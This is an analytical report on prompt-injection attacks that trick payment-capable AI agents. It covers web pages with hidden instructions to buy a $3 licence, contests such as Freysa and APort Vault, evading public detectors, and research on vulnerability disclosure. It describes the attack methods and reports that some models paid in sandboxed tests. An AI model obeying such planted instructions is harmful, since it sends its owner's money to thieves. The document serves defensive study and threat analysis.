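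One reply to Bargury is that vendors ignore arguments about architecture until someone shows them a loss. Bounty programmes encourage this view. 0DIN's *Program Scope*, for example, rewards injections against applications when they cause unauthorised actions. Bargury partly agrees, writing that organisations can't make informed choices without "visceral examples". His later conference talk included full attacks on major assistants and explained which kinds of safeguard hold.

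The two cases give this reply only modest support. x402warden's working demonstration led to a validated report and a payment, but no visible change to AgentKit. Adversa's demonstration led to an acknowledgement. Bankr, by contrast, blocked Grok's replies after a thief had taken real tokens. The three cases suggest that vendors respond more to actual losses, which an honest researcher can't supply, than to demonstrations. But three cases can't establish a rule, and Bankr may have had an easier fix to make.

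These cases fit Bargury's argument better, though they don't test its most controversial part. Both reports described architectural problems that the companies could have fixed in ordinary code, so private notice was reasonable even by his standards. But neither report led to a fix that outsiders can see. The attack on Gemini is closer to the single injection he has in mind, because it only changed what the model wrote. Google doesn't accept reports of that kind, and the attack became less effective without one.

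Thacker's remaining 5% may matter more for money than his estimate implies. His example is an AI system that reads security logs and decides which threats deserve an alert. If planted text makes it overlook a threat, the only check outside the model that would catch the mistake is a person reviewing everything. An agent that chooses between approved suppliers has the same problem, because the authorization check will allow a payment to the wrong supplier if that supplier is approved and the amount is under the cap. For agents like these, Thacker advises improving the model and its filters as far as possible and accepting the remaining risk, so the owner has to know about it.

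## Public reports of web pages planted to make agents pay

x402warden and Adversa each demonstrated an attack that, as far as anyone knows, no thief had yet used. During 2026 security companies also published pages they had found on the open web, where strangers had already planted instructions for passing agents. A few of these pages ask for money.

### A three-dollar licence

The security company Zscaler described two such campaigns in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, around the start of July 2026. In one, a website poses as documentation for a Python library. Hidden text tells an agent that it must buy a $3 developer licence to clear an error, by card or with a small transfer of the cryptocurrency Ether. The site's owner packed the page with search terms so that agents looking for help with the library would find it. People who open the page also see a demand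 for payment, so the scam targets human developers too.

Zscaler doesn't say how it found this page. It traced the others through an account on GitHub, a code-hosting service, where ten repositories each led to a site of this kind. The second campaign was a single site posing as DeBank, a service for tracking crypto holdings. Ten of these eleven sites appear to be the work of one person or group, so the count is little evidence of how common such pages are.

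The only agent known to have paid was Zscaler's own. The company built an agent with a web browser and a payment tool, gave it no real money and no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models. The agent paid when running on four of them, two versions of Meta's Llama and two of Google's Gemini. Zscaler doesn't say how many times it ran each model. The scammer's wallet had received real payments, but they were larger than the page requested, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier attacks. Other agents may have paid by card, which wouldn't appear in the wallet's blockchain records.

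Zscaler nevertheless wrote that its tests demonstrated "measurable real-world impact". OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), another machine-written entry, recorded financial losses, although Zscaler's report doesn't show that an agent lost anyone's money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026), a news story in Infosecurity Magazine, correctly attributed the results to sandboxed tests.

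Amit Banker, a research director at Zscaler, said in SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* that he suspected the scammer kept the payments small to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. If so, a spending cap is the wrong defence, because Bankr's default limit of $500 a day would allow more than 160 of these payments. A list of permitted recipients would block the first one, as would requiring a person to approve every transaction, which Banker recommends.

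The fake DeBank site has hidden text that tries to make AI assistants recommend it as the genuine service, but it did not ask for payment. When Zscaler also supplied the real DeBank site, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. Owners can apply this result now by giving an agent the correct addresses of the financial services it uses.

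### How much planted text is malicious

Most planted text has nothing to do with payments. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion pages a month, and published its findings on 23 April. It looked for known phrases, used Gemini to judge their intent and had people check the results. Most of what it found was pranks, guidance for AI summaries, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away. A small number of texts were written to steal data or delete files, and Google thought individual site owners had written most of these too, as experiments or pranks.

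The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the number of malicious texts or their share of the total, so readers can't tell whether the increase was a few texts or thousands.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl's October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases, then reviewed the matches. More than half were false alarms, such as tutorials about prompt injection. The rest were 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million addresses. The researchers found more using two services that scan internet-connected servers, for a total of 15,387 instructions.

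Over half of these instructions are meant only to make a model produce garbage. Another 4,093 are meant to protect personal or copyrighted material from AI systems, 3,096 to expose bots, and 1,521 to promote a product, person or website. Only 157 are meant to make an agent run harmful commands and 13 to extract secrets, together about 1% of the total. No category covers payment theft. Pages planted to steal payments may be very rare, or the search may have missed them, since it could not detect disguised wording or pages that show the planted text only to agents.

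Unit 42, the research group of the network security company Palo Alto Networks, gives a more worrying account in *Fooling AI Agents*, published on 3 March. Four of the 12 cases it describes are aimed at payments: a paid subscription, a donation, a pair of running shoes and a transfer of $5,000. Of all the planted text in the company's data, 28.6% was meant to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 9.5% to get approval from an AI content moderator. Unit 42 doesn't give the total behind these percentages.

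Unit 42 and Google disagree partly about whether some of these texts are jokes. Unit 42 grades severity by the action requested, so it rates a hidden instruction for an AI to delete its database as critical, however unlikely any system is to obey. Google's reading seems more plausible for crude commands like that. The payment cases are harder to dismiss as jokes, because a working payment link would bring its owner real money. Even so, the donation request comes from a site offering 3D models, and its owner may have seen it as cheeky fundraising.

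Planted instructions seldom work on a model that is only reading a page. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the instructions on 13 models that had been asked to summarise the pages, and the models obeyed in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate reached 8% for small models reading plain text. Zscaler's failure rate was higher, at four in 26, but its agent had a payment tool and was reading a page written to exploit such a tool. Neither experiment measured how often an ordinary user's agent would pay.

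### Copied texts and common owners

Several of these reports suggest that planted pages share templates. The claim seems to start with Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, an April report from the security company Forcepoint that describes ten sites, two of them aimed at payments. Sewani infers from one hidden paragraph on one site that several attackers share a template or toolkit, perhaps to test which AI systems obey. The report shows no second page with the same text. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* attributed the claim to Forcepoint alone and noted that neither Forcepoint nor Google had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

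Khodayari and colleagues published much better evidence of repetition the same month. They grouped the instructions by shared wording and found 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of instances. But repeated wording can have several causes. One template appears on 1,463 pages at only two hosts, so one or two owners probably pasted it across their own sites. Another appears on about a thousand hosts, roughly once on each, which could be due to a popular server configuration or one owner with many servers. The most common template appears on 373 hosts, and people may well have copied it from one another. Khodayari and colleagues say their data doesn't show coordination. Their method also exaggerates the repetition somewhat, because searching for known phrases misses instructions with new wording.

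If strangers copy planted text from public sources, publishing a working text could create more attackers, although a filter for a few dozen templates would catch most of their attacks. If one operator runs many sites, the attack spreads without publication, and closing the operator's accounts would stop more of it than a filter would. Zscaler's ten sites fit the single-operator explanation.

There is little sign so far that thieves copy from researchers. Google searched the public web up to February 2026 for data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025 and found no significant use of them. Khodayari and colleagues checked archived copies, from a year earlier, of the pages they studied. About two thirds already contained planted text, so those site owners can't have got the idea from the reports published in 2026. Neither finding is strong evidence about payment theft in particular,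 where the incentive to copy a successful attack would be stronger.

### What a published address is worth

Zscaler published the 11 web addresses, the 10 repositories and the scammer's wallet address. Unit 42 listed 16 web addresses and three payment links. A company can filter out the web addresses so that its agents can't open them, and set its wallet software to refuse transfers to the listed wallet. It can also search its logs for earlier visits and might find a $3 payment that nobody noticed. The payment processor can use the payment links to close the account behind them.

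Paine (2023) notes in *Indicators of Compromise*, a guide from the Internet Engineering Task Force, that organisations can share indicators easily and use them even with limited resources. The guide also discusses the "Pyramid of Pain", which ranks indicators by how hard they are for an attacker to replace. Web addresses rank fairly low. Blocking an address still works if the scammer rewords the page, whereas a filter that looks for the old text fails. But the scammer can get around the block by moving to a new address, which takes minutes and costs a few dollars. After that, the old address is useful only for searching logs for past visits.

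Attackers sometimes keep using a site after it has been publicly reported. The site selling running shoes was on Unit 42's list in March and on Zscaler's in July. Its owner had apparently kept it up through four months of publicity, perhaps because few agents' owners were blocking it. The site was linked to the same GitHub account as the other nine, so Unit 42 had published a clue that could have led to them. Zscaler doesn't say whether it started from that clue.

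Some indicators point to pages whose owners aren't thieves. Unit 42's list includes a page by a blogger, Bailey, who had explained the planted text in *Consent, LLM scrapers, and poisoning the well* as a protest against companies that take writing to train AI. The text gives a model a long, pointless task. Sewani's list includes a site with text asking for AI summaries to credit its owner and mention consulting work. By 23 April, OffSeq's *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), an entry in a threat feed, had copied that site's address and the address of the site demanding $5,000, without describing either. A company that loads the feed into its filter would block both, and the owner of the harmless site might never learn why visitors had disappeared.

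### Publishing an attack that is already in use

An embargo does little good here, because the owner of a planted page already knows the method and doesn't want to fix anything. Publication mostly informs defenders, though it can also give imitators the idea. It also alerts the attacker, which can spoil an investigation, so a discoverer may have reason to contact the police, the payment processor or the web host first. Zscaler doesn't mention contacting GitHub or the card processor. Unit 42 shared its findings with the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that exchange such information.

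The makers of the models that paid can do something about the problem. Zscaler named the four models but doesn't say whether it told Google or Meta beforehand. Naming the models helps agent owners choose a safer one and gives a scammer very little, since a scammer can show a planted page to 26 models as easily as to four.

None of the three security companies withheld much that an imitator would want. Zscaler published screenshots of the hidden text and explained how the page concealed it. Unit 42 catalogued 22 techniques, with annotated screenshots, and put a notice at the top of its report asking AI agents not to follow the examples. Screenshots make the text slightly harder to copy and less likely to hijack an agent that reads the report. But publishing a planted page's address discloses nearly as much as publishing the text itself, because anyone can open the page and read its source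 while it stays up.

The companies did withhold their detection logic. Zscaler gives only the name of its rule, so only its customers can use the rule, whereas some developers release whole detectors as software.

Security companies profit from attention to threats, and all three reports advertise products that block these pages. Zscaler's *CXO Monthly Roundup* (2026), a newsletter for executives, featured the finding under the heading "AI Agents Are Getting Phished". Unit 42 and Sewani both describe planted text as "actively weaponized", though neither documents a successful theft. Google wants people to trust its own agents with the web, so it has the opposite incentive, and its report is calmer. These interests are a good reason to discount how alarming or calm each report sounds, but they don't make the addresses or the test results false.

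The most useful missing figures are how many customers' agents opened one of the payment pages and how many of those agents then paid. The three companies filter web traffic, so they are better placed than most to estimate the first number, but none of them published it.

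## Detectors and payment checks whose workings are public

Zscaler published the addresses of the planted pages it found but kept its detection rule for its own customers. Other developers publish an entire defence, including the code, the rules and sometimes the exact scores that trigger an alarm. A thief can download all of this as easily as an agent's owner can. How much this helps the thief depends mostly on what the defence examines, because a thief can easily reword a web page but still needs an account to receive the money.

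### Rules a thief may read

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A key is easier to keep secret than a system's design because fewer people handle it. If the key leaks, its owner can change it quickly, while replacing a design is slow and expensive. Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't require anyone to publish a design, but cryptographers usually do so that outsiders can look for faults in it.

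An authorization check can meet this standard. Suppose an agent's owner caps each payment at $50 and permits three recipients: a weather service, a web host and a stationery shop. A thief reads both rules, then plants text that makes the model request a payment. The check refuses any payment to the thief's wallet, and it refuses a $60 payment to the stationery shop because that exceeds the cap. The thief can still make the agent pay the shop $50, but gains nothing unless the thief owns the shop or can collect the goods.

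A thief who had never seen the rules could have caused the same $50 payment by luck. Reading them helps a thief avoid some failed attempts and may help the thief choose which company to break into, but it provides no new way to take the money. Security depends on the secrecy of the wallet's signing key and the password for editing the list.

The list provides most of the protection here. A $50 cap on each payment still lets a thief request $50 repeatedly, so a daily limit is needed as well. If that limit is $200, the owner knows in advance that a thief can take at most $200 a day, whether the thief has read how the checks work or gets past them by luck.

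A detector that works by scores, by contrast, is easier to evade once its workings are public. Suppose a classifier scores each web page from 0 to 100 for its resemblance to an injection, and blocks any page above 70. If the classifier and the threshold are published, a thief can revise a page in private until it scores 69, then show the agent only that version. The score does not limit the loss, which could be the wallet's whole balance.

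A rule isn't safe to publish just because it is ordinary code. David C's objection applies to a list of forbidden phrases, even though it is as fixed as a list of recipients, because an attacker can choose other words. If a published rule accepts any price up to 20% above the quote, a dishonest seller can add 19%. The useful test is whether an attacker can satisfy the rule and still profit from money the owner hasn't agreed to risk.

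### Attackers who know the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that adaptive attackers defeated most of the 12 published defences they tested. Many evaluations still leave such attackers out. *PIDS-Bench*, for example, a benchmark of injection detectors from September 2026, assumes an attacker who uses six fixed kinds of injection and learns nothing from the detector's answers. A good score on such a test is weak evidence of how a detector will perform once thieves have a copy of it.

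Code that checks an agent's output seems to withstand attacks longer than a model's own judgement. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defences, learning from each response over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held was ordinary code that checked each response before the user received it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The attacks were aimed at hidden text, not money, but a payment check sits in a similar place, between the model's output and its effect.

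With wallets, unlike with hidden text, the conditions of a transaction can change after a check has approved it. Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, tested several checks on 260 scripted scenarios, 140 of them harmful. A fixed list of permitted contracts and recipients stopped 71.4% of the harmful ones. In all 40 that it missed, the attacker changed the conditions after approval, for example by raising the fee on a token. Hiding the list would not have prevented these failures, because the check ran before the change.

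Ghosh's own system attaches limits to the transaction, and the wallet cancels it if the result would break them. It stopped 93.6% of the harmful scenarios. In ten of these, the attacker could read the limits before the transaction settled but still found no profitable attack within them. The system failed in nine scenarios, in which an attacker who knew the rules drained money slowly through transactions that each obeyed them. A budget of $5,000 per session, which the owner had accepted as the amount at risk, kept the loss in those cases to at most $4,760.

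Ghosh wrote both the system and the scenarios, so the percentages may not carry over to real thefts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposed a broader test in June, in which attackers know the policy and may also try to persuade the person who approves payments. It treated the outcome of that test as an open question.

### Twenty kinds of fraud and a public detector

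Many of the ways to take an agent's money don't involve an injection. Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, set out twenty and tested how well a set of detectors recognised each one. Both work for Gordon AI, and they released the detectors as free software in September. The detectors sent 6.5% of honest sessions for review, and performed no better than that on eight of the twenty kinds of fraud:

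| Family | Kinds of fraud | Missed (no better than chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches of payment rules | Spending over the agent's limit; too many payments in a short time; purchases outside the agent's field; a substituted recipient; reuse of a payment's identifier; a false identity | Purchases outside the agent's field; a substituted recipient |
| Patterns across several payments | Amounts that creep upwards; one sum split into several; rotating recipients; laundering through services | Rotating recipients; laundering through services |
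| Genuine sellers who take too much | Overcharging; charging some customers more; invented fees; fees added step by step; profiting from repeated attempts; delivering a cheaper version | Overcharging; charging some customers more; invented fees; delivering a cheaper version |
| The agent's own conduct | Obeying an injection; planning to evade a limit; acting against its stated intention; relying on a poisoned tool description | None |

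Srivastava and Paul generated the test sessions by computer. They took prices from 1,647 live services and based other settings, such as how often payments fail, on 1,068 real settlements. This made the traffic more realistic than invented figures would have, but the settlements came from only six agents, one of which made 81.6% of the payments. Most kinds of fraud had only about 30 test sessions, so a small difference between two detection rates could be due to chance.

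The detectors caught 3% of overcharging, and keeping the threshold secret would hardly have improved on that, because honest prices also change between quote and payment. In the generated traffic, 14.6% of honest purchases exceeded the quote by more than 15%. Dishonest sellers added between 15% and 70%, so many of their prices looked normal whether or not the seller had read the detectors' code. According to Srivastava and Paul, a much higher detection rate would mean refusing about a fifth of legitimate purchases.

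The detectors caught 6% of the cases in which an attack substituted the recipient, but a list of permitted recipients would block every substitute that wasn't on it. An owner who reads the results can add the list where the detectors are weak. A thief can also learn from the results which frauds are likely to succeed, although most of those are old card-payment tricks that dishonest sellers already know.

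Srivastava and Paul defend the release in roughly this way, arguing that the frauds are familiar to practitioners, that agents now face them at machine speed, and that defenders have had no way to measure the problem. "Withholding the measurement does not withhold the attacks", they write. This is a good defence of publishing the list of frauds and the test, but a weaker one of publishing the detectors, because a thief with a copy of a detector can practise attacks against it.

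The release limits that risk in two ways. Each operator fits the thresholds to its own agents' honest traffic, so the public code reveals the method but not the thresholds a particular operator uses. Those thresholds work a little like a cryptographic key, but a weak one, because a regular seller could estimate them from an agent's past purchases. Srivastava and Paul also withheld the software they use to simulate adaptive attackers. They published no results against such attackers either, so nobody outside the company can say how much less effective the detectors become once a thief has studied them.

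The project's most useful finding for owners may be that detectors can cost more than the payments they protect. The median payment in the real data was $0.007. Srivastava and Paul assume that having a person review one payment costs $1, 143 times as much. On the test traffic, using the detectors to protect $18 in payments would have cost $138, including $123 for reviews. Even at ten cents a review, the total cost would exceed the value of the payments.

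The problem disappears as payments get larger. Protection breaks even at a median payment of around five cents, and above fifty cents the costs resemble those of an ordinary fraud department. Banker's advice that a person approve every transaction would therefore suit an agent that might pay $3 for a fake software licence, but not one that buys thousands of weather forecasts at a fraction of a cent each. The latter has to rely on automatic checks, and a person can only review the agent as a whole once enough suspicious payments have built up.

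### The argument that publication does more good than harm

In *AgentTrust* (2026), the independent researcher Chenglin Yang makes a fuller case for publishing detection logic. Yang's free program, also called AgentTrust, examines each action an agent proposes and allows it, warns about it, blocks it or asks for a review. Most of its 170 rules concern single actions, such as deleting a file. It also looks for seven attack patterns with several steps, each of which may seem harmless. These patterns cover stealing data, collecting passwords, installing software that survives a restart, gaining extra privileges, tampering with software that others will install, opening a remote connection for the attacker, and destroying data. None is specifically about payments, but a thief who collects passwords may not need to trick the agent into paying.

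Yang calls the seven patterns "an abbreviated catalog of how to abuse an agent" but judges publishing them a net benefit, because they already appear in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, and in standard manuals for security testers. Yang also argues that a public detector helps defenders who can't afford to hire such testers.

Yang's point about the catalogue holds for the attack patterns, because anyone who can read AgentTrust can also read MITRE ATT&CK. But it leaves out the detection logic, which is the part an adaptive attacker would want. AgentTrust discloses which sequences it recognises, and therefore which it doesn't, and no catalogue of attacks contains that.

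Poorer defenders benefit only if the detector works, and Yang's own tests don't show that it does. Switching off the part that looks for sequences didn't change the program's accuracy. Yang explains that each test scenario consisted of a single action, so no sequence could occur. That explanation is fair, but it means the tests didn't measure the benefit of the seven patterns.

The rest of the program has better support. It gave the right verdict in 95.0% of 300 scenarios that Yang wrote and in 96.7% of 630 others. But Yang had revised the rules before the second result, so that result doesn't show how well they work against unfamiliar attacks. A small company with no protection would probably gain more from using these rules than it would lose because thieves can read them too. Yang advises against relying on them alone, which would be less safe.

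AgentTrust also lets users add their own rules without altering the published program. If a user runs a few private rules alongside the public ones, a thief who tests an attack on the public copy can't be sure it will work against that user. This reduces the risk of publishing the rules, but only for users who add private ones.

*AgentTrust* and *Agentic Commerce Bench* both describe publication as a net positive. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a review of public injection detectors that includes a working method of bypassing them, describes its own publication the same way. Their agreement is weak evidence, because researchers who concluded the opposite would probably have kept their work private. None of the three papers measures how much its release helped attackers.

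### Banks that strangers could try to rob

Public contests reward people for defeating a defence whose rules they know. In a forerunner of these contests in November 2024, an AI agent named Freysa controlled a pot of cryptocurrency and was instructed never to give it away. Players paid a fee to send it a message, and most of each fee went into the pot. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that 195 players made 482 attempts before one of them misled the agent about what its payment function was for and won $47,316.

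Willison points out in *0xfreysa/agent* that the organisers had published Freysa's instructions and source code, so players could study the whole defence before paying to test it. That may have shortened the game, but there was no version with hidden instructions to compare it with. The more basic problem was that the prize depended on the model's judgement, with no authorization check to block the transfer once the model had agreed to it.

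In March 2026, APort Technologies ran a contest with such a check in place. Its APort Vault was a simulated bank with AI agents as tellers, and players tried to talk them into forbidden transfers. The prizes totaled $6,500, including $5,000 for the hardest of five levels. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) counts 4,371 attempts in 1,128 sessions, nearly all of them within one week. Uchi Uchibeke founded APort Technologies, which develops the check.

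The announcement on CTFtime (2026), a calendar of security contests, gave the main restrictions at each level. The second level, for example, allowed payments of up to $2,500 to three approved recipients, and the third allowed up to $500 to one. Players didn't receive the full policy. One complained that some levels had been impossible until the organisers revealed the approved addresses, days after the start.

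At the fifth level the agent had no permission to pay anyone. The organisers had announced that this level would deny everything, and one player learned from the refusals which permission was missing. The player posted this on CTFtime and objected that nobody could win the prize. Uchibeke answered that a player could win by getting past the check, but in a later account, *What We Learned from 4,437 AI Guardrail Decisions*, called the level "unwinnable by design". The complaint was partly fair, because the organisers had offered $5,000 for beating that level. The episode fits Kerckhoffs's principle, because knowing the rule did not help the player get past the check.

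*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026), an early paper on the contest, reported that 74.6% of attempts succeeded at the first level, where the agent could pay anyone, and none of 879 succeeded at the fifth, where it could pay nobody. These figures mainly confirm that the software applied its settings.

The September paper contains a better test. Uchibeke replayed the players' messages to 14 models from eight developers, once with the check and once without it. The most informative results come from the three middle levels, where the rules allowed payments to some recipients and not others:

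| Levels 2 to 4 | Model alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Runs with a successful payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Runs with a payment to a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |

The check achieved its zero while refusing only 187 of the 25,640 payment requests it received at these levels, and 148 of those 187 named a forbidden recipient. It prevented losses without improving the models' judgement, since they requested payments about as often with the check as without it.

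Without the check, only 0.18% of runs produced a forbidden payment. The 140 forbidden payments came from just 24 of 790 sessions, and 67 of them came from a single session. About four fifths came from conversations in which a player falsely claimed that the bank had already verified the recipient. That claim misled seven of the models, but it could not have affected the check, which compares the recipient with the list and doesn't read the conversation.

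Five models made no forbidden payments, but Uchibeke gives two reasons why a good model may not be enough. All five still requested payments in at least a third of runs on a shared set of prompts, and a different set of attacks might get them to make forbidden payments. The second reason is stronger, because the rules allowed many of the payments that the models requested. For an owner with a large balance, 0.18% is still far too high.

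The zero is a less impressive scientific result than it looks, because code that compares a recipient with a list will always refuse a name that isn't there unless the code has a fault. The test is useful evidence that this code had no fault that thousands of attempts could expose. It provides little evidence about fraudulent payments to approved recipients, which Uchibeke didn't try to identify. The players also sent no ordinary customers' requests, so the test didn't measure how often the check would refuse an honest payment.

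The version of the check used in the contest examined each payment separately, so it could miss a series of small payments that together exceeded what the owner intended. Uchibeke acknowledged this and announced that the next version would keep running totals. Bankr's daily limit serves the same purpose, and neither safeguard needs to be secret.

Uchibeke released nearly all the data: records of 225,964 runs, the players' messages, the rules for each level and the code for scoring the results. The company withheld the signing keys and the software for running the contest. Publishing the rules while withholding the keys follows Kerckhoffs's recommendation. The release also lets sceptics recalculate the results, which is important because Uchibeke designed, ran and analysed a test of the company's own product. One promised safeguard, a sample of about 300 runs for people to label, is missing.

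Releasing the players' messages is harder to justify, because some of them worked. Uchibeke withheld the contest software on the grounds that a ready-made tool for attacking a live system carries a different risk from the attacks alone. The results suggest that a copied message would rarely work. No attack at the middle levels led more than five of the 14 models to make a forbidden payment, and most of the successful ones worked on only one or two. A copied message could still work on an agent without a payment check. Other researchers needed the messages to repeat the experiment, but Uchibeke could have shared the successful ones with them on request.

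### What secrecy hides, and from whom

A developer who keeps a detector secret also hides its faults from the people who depend on it. *Confidently Wrong* found that several public detectors missed indirect injections and flagged harmless text, which anyone could check because the developers had released the detectors. An independent audit of Ghosh's first draft also found that the system could mistake part of a theft for a legitimate payment, and Ghosh corrected this and measured the effect.

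Buyers of a detector whose workings are secret have to rely on the seller's figures, which can be true but misleading. Srivastava and Paul's detectors caught 26% of attacks when allowed to send 1% of honest traffic for review, and 69% when allowed to send 20%. A seller could advertise the 69% and leave out the false alarms. If the code is public, customers can measure both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate on their own traffic.

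Hiding a detector's workings doesn't reliably keep them secret either, because attackers can infer them from its answers. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) warns that detectors can fail badly against attackers who know them or have "sufficient query access", meaning enough chances to try inputs and see what happens. At APort's fifth level, for example, a player learned from the refusals which permission the agent lacked. A thief may also be able to study a commercial detector by buying a subscription.

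Each failed attack on a live system takes time and leaves a record that may set off an alert. Each message to Freysa also cost money, from $10 at the start to more than $400 by the end. A thief who has downloaded a copy of the system can test attacks in private as often as necessary. Secrecy therefore delays a thief somewhat and may give the defender a warning, if someone reads the logs. Nobody seems to have measured how long the delay lasts for an agent with a wallet.

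A developer can get some of the benefits of review without releasing everything, for example by publishing error rates, inviting auditors or sharing detection guidance with selected defenders. The case for full release is strongest when, in addition to the detector, an authorization check limits who can be paid and how much. A thief who gets a planted page past the detector then still needs a permitted recipient who will hand over the money, and can take no more than the cap.

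That protection is missing when the thief is a genuine seller on the owner's list. A detector may then be the only defence against overcharging or invented fees, so in principle keeping its workings secret matters more. For now, secrecy would protect very little, because the detectors in *Agentic Commerce Bench* did no better than chance on four of the six frauds by genuine sellers.

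## What publication did to vendors and to attackers in ordinary software

Nobody appears to have measured how publishing an attack on an AI agent that makes payments changes what vendors or thieves do. For ordinary software, economists began to measure both effects in the early 2000s. Supporters of full disclosure argued that publicity forced vendors to release patches, and opponents argued that it left users defenceless until a patch arrived. Both can be right, so the size of each effect matters. The best-known estimates use data from 2001 to 2007, mostly about programs people installed on their own machines, and they apply only partly to AI agents.

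### Pressure on vendors

A vendor pays to write and test a patch, while its customers bear most of the losses from an attack. If only the vendor and the discoverer know about a flaw, the vendor loses little by delaying the patch. Publication lets customers complain, take precautions or buy from someone else. Publication may also worry investors, since Telang and Wattal found in 2005 that companies lost market value when flaws in their software became public.

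Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, tested whether this pressure works. They combined records from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports to vendors and later publishes advisories, with records from SecurityFocus, a company that ran a mailing list where people who found flaws often posted them without waiting for a patch. Some flaws were public from the start, some became public later, and others stayed private until the patch came out.

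Survival analysis, a method from medical research, can account for flaws that still had no patch when the study ended and flaws that went from private to public partway through, both of which would make simple averages misleading. For each day, the researcher compares the share of unpatched public flaws that get a patch that day with the share of unpatched private flaws that do. A flaw that becomes public on day 30 counts as private before then and as public afterwards. Together, these comparisons give the ratio between the two daily patching rates.

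Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch a flaw on a given day, or 2.37 times as likely. If ten in every thousand private flaws got a patch that day, about 24 in every thousand similar public flaws would. Immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The final version of the study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), reported essentially the same effect, with disclosure making a patch nearly two and a half times as likely at any moment. Vendors eventually patched most flaws, so these results don't mean that disclosure more than doubled the number that got a patch.

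Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source developers were quicker than closed-source vendors. Vendors were also faster when CERT/CC had handled the flaw. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues suggest that this is because CERT/CC had better lines of communication with vendors and gave them useful analysis of each flaw. If so, some vendors that seem reluctant to patch may be slow because the report reached the wrong person or explained the problem badly.

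### The same data plotted again

A simpler look at the data seems to contradict all this. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, plotted the share of flaws that remained unpatched over time. Publicly disclosed flaws stayed unpatched longer than those that only the vendor knew about.

The blogger's explanation is that people who found the most dangerous flaws tended to report them privately, and vendors worked on dangerous flaws first. Privately reported flaws would then get faster patches even if publicity did speed vendors up. To check this, the blogger fitted a statistical model that controlled for severity, year and type of vendor, and concluded that patches for privately reported flaws took 35% longer on average. That would support the popular argument that publicity speeds vendors up.

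The printed results don't seem to support the blogger's conclusion, however. The model estimates the daily rate of patching, and the average ratio of the rate for private flaws to the rate for public ones is about 1.35, which would normally mean that private flaws got patches sooner. The blogger's reading would be correct only if the public and private labels in the data were swapped. At average severity, the printed coefficients also give a ratio of about 2.8 for 2001, 1.4 for 2002 and 0.7 for 2003, so the effect changes direction within three years of data. The blogger called the model's general quality "very poor", and a rough re-analysis of this kind doesn't overturn the published estimate.

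It does show how much the estimate depends on the discoverer's choice of what to make public. A model can adjust for a flaw's severity score but not for everything the discoverer knew. Publication looks less effective than it is when discoverers publish because a vendor has ignored them, since this adds slow vendors to the public group, and more effective than it is when they publish because a patch is nearly ready. Notes on a 2011 conference talk, posted by an attendee on the blog rud.is, lend the published finding a little support. They record that vendors patched immediately disclosed flaws faster than other flaws.

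For AI agents, the argument about pressure is strongest when the vendor can change ordinary code. Customers can check whether a toolkit now has a payment cap, and can complain if it doesn't. Pressure to fix the injection itself is less useful, since a vendor might block only the published wording. An economist comparing dates would count that as a fast fix, so studies of agents would need to record what the vendor changed as well as when.

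Publication doesn't seem to have made Coinbase or xAI fix the flaws faster, although x402warden's article has been public for almost eight months and Adversa's for more than three. Two cases are too few to refute an average effect, and either company may have made a fix without announcing it. But both had received the report before publication, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain the delay.

### Attacks before and after a patch

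Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used traffic recorded by 14 honeypots to study attackers. Honeypots are computers that imitate ordinary machines on the internet to attract attacks. They have no real users, so almost any traffic that reaches them is suspect. The recordings covered nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. The researchers picked 328 flaws at random from a public catalogue and searched the traffic using signatures, rules for recognising an attack on a particular flaw. They found attacks on only 44 of the flaws.

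They expected publication to have opposing effects, and set these out in a small model of an attacker's profits. In slightly simplified notation, an attack is worthwhile if

K × (g × v × (1 − p) − c) > F

where K is the number of attacks the attacker can launch, g is the gain from each success, v is the share of systems that have the flaw, p is the share of users who have already installed the patch, c is the cost of each attempt and F is the cost of getting working exploit code.

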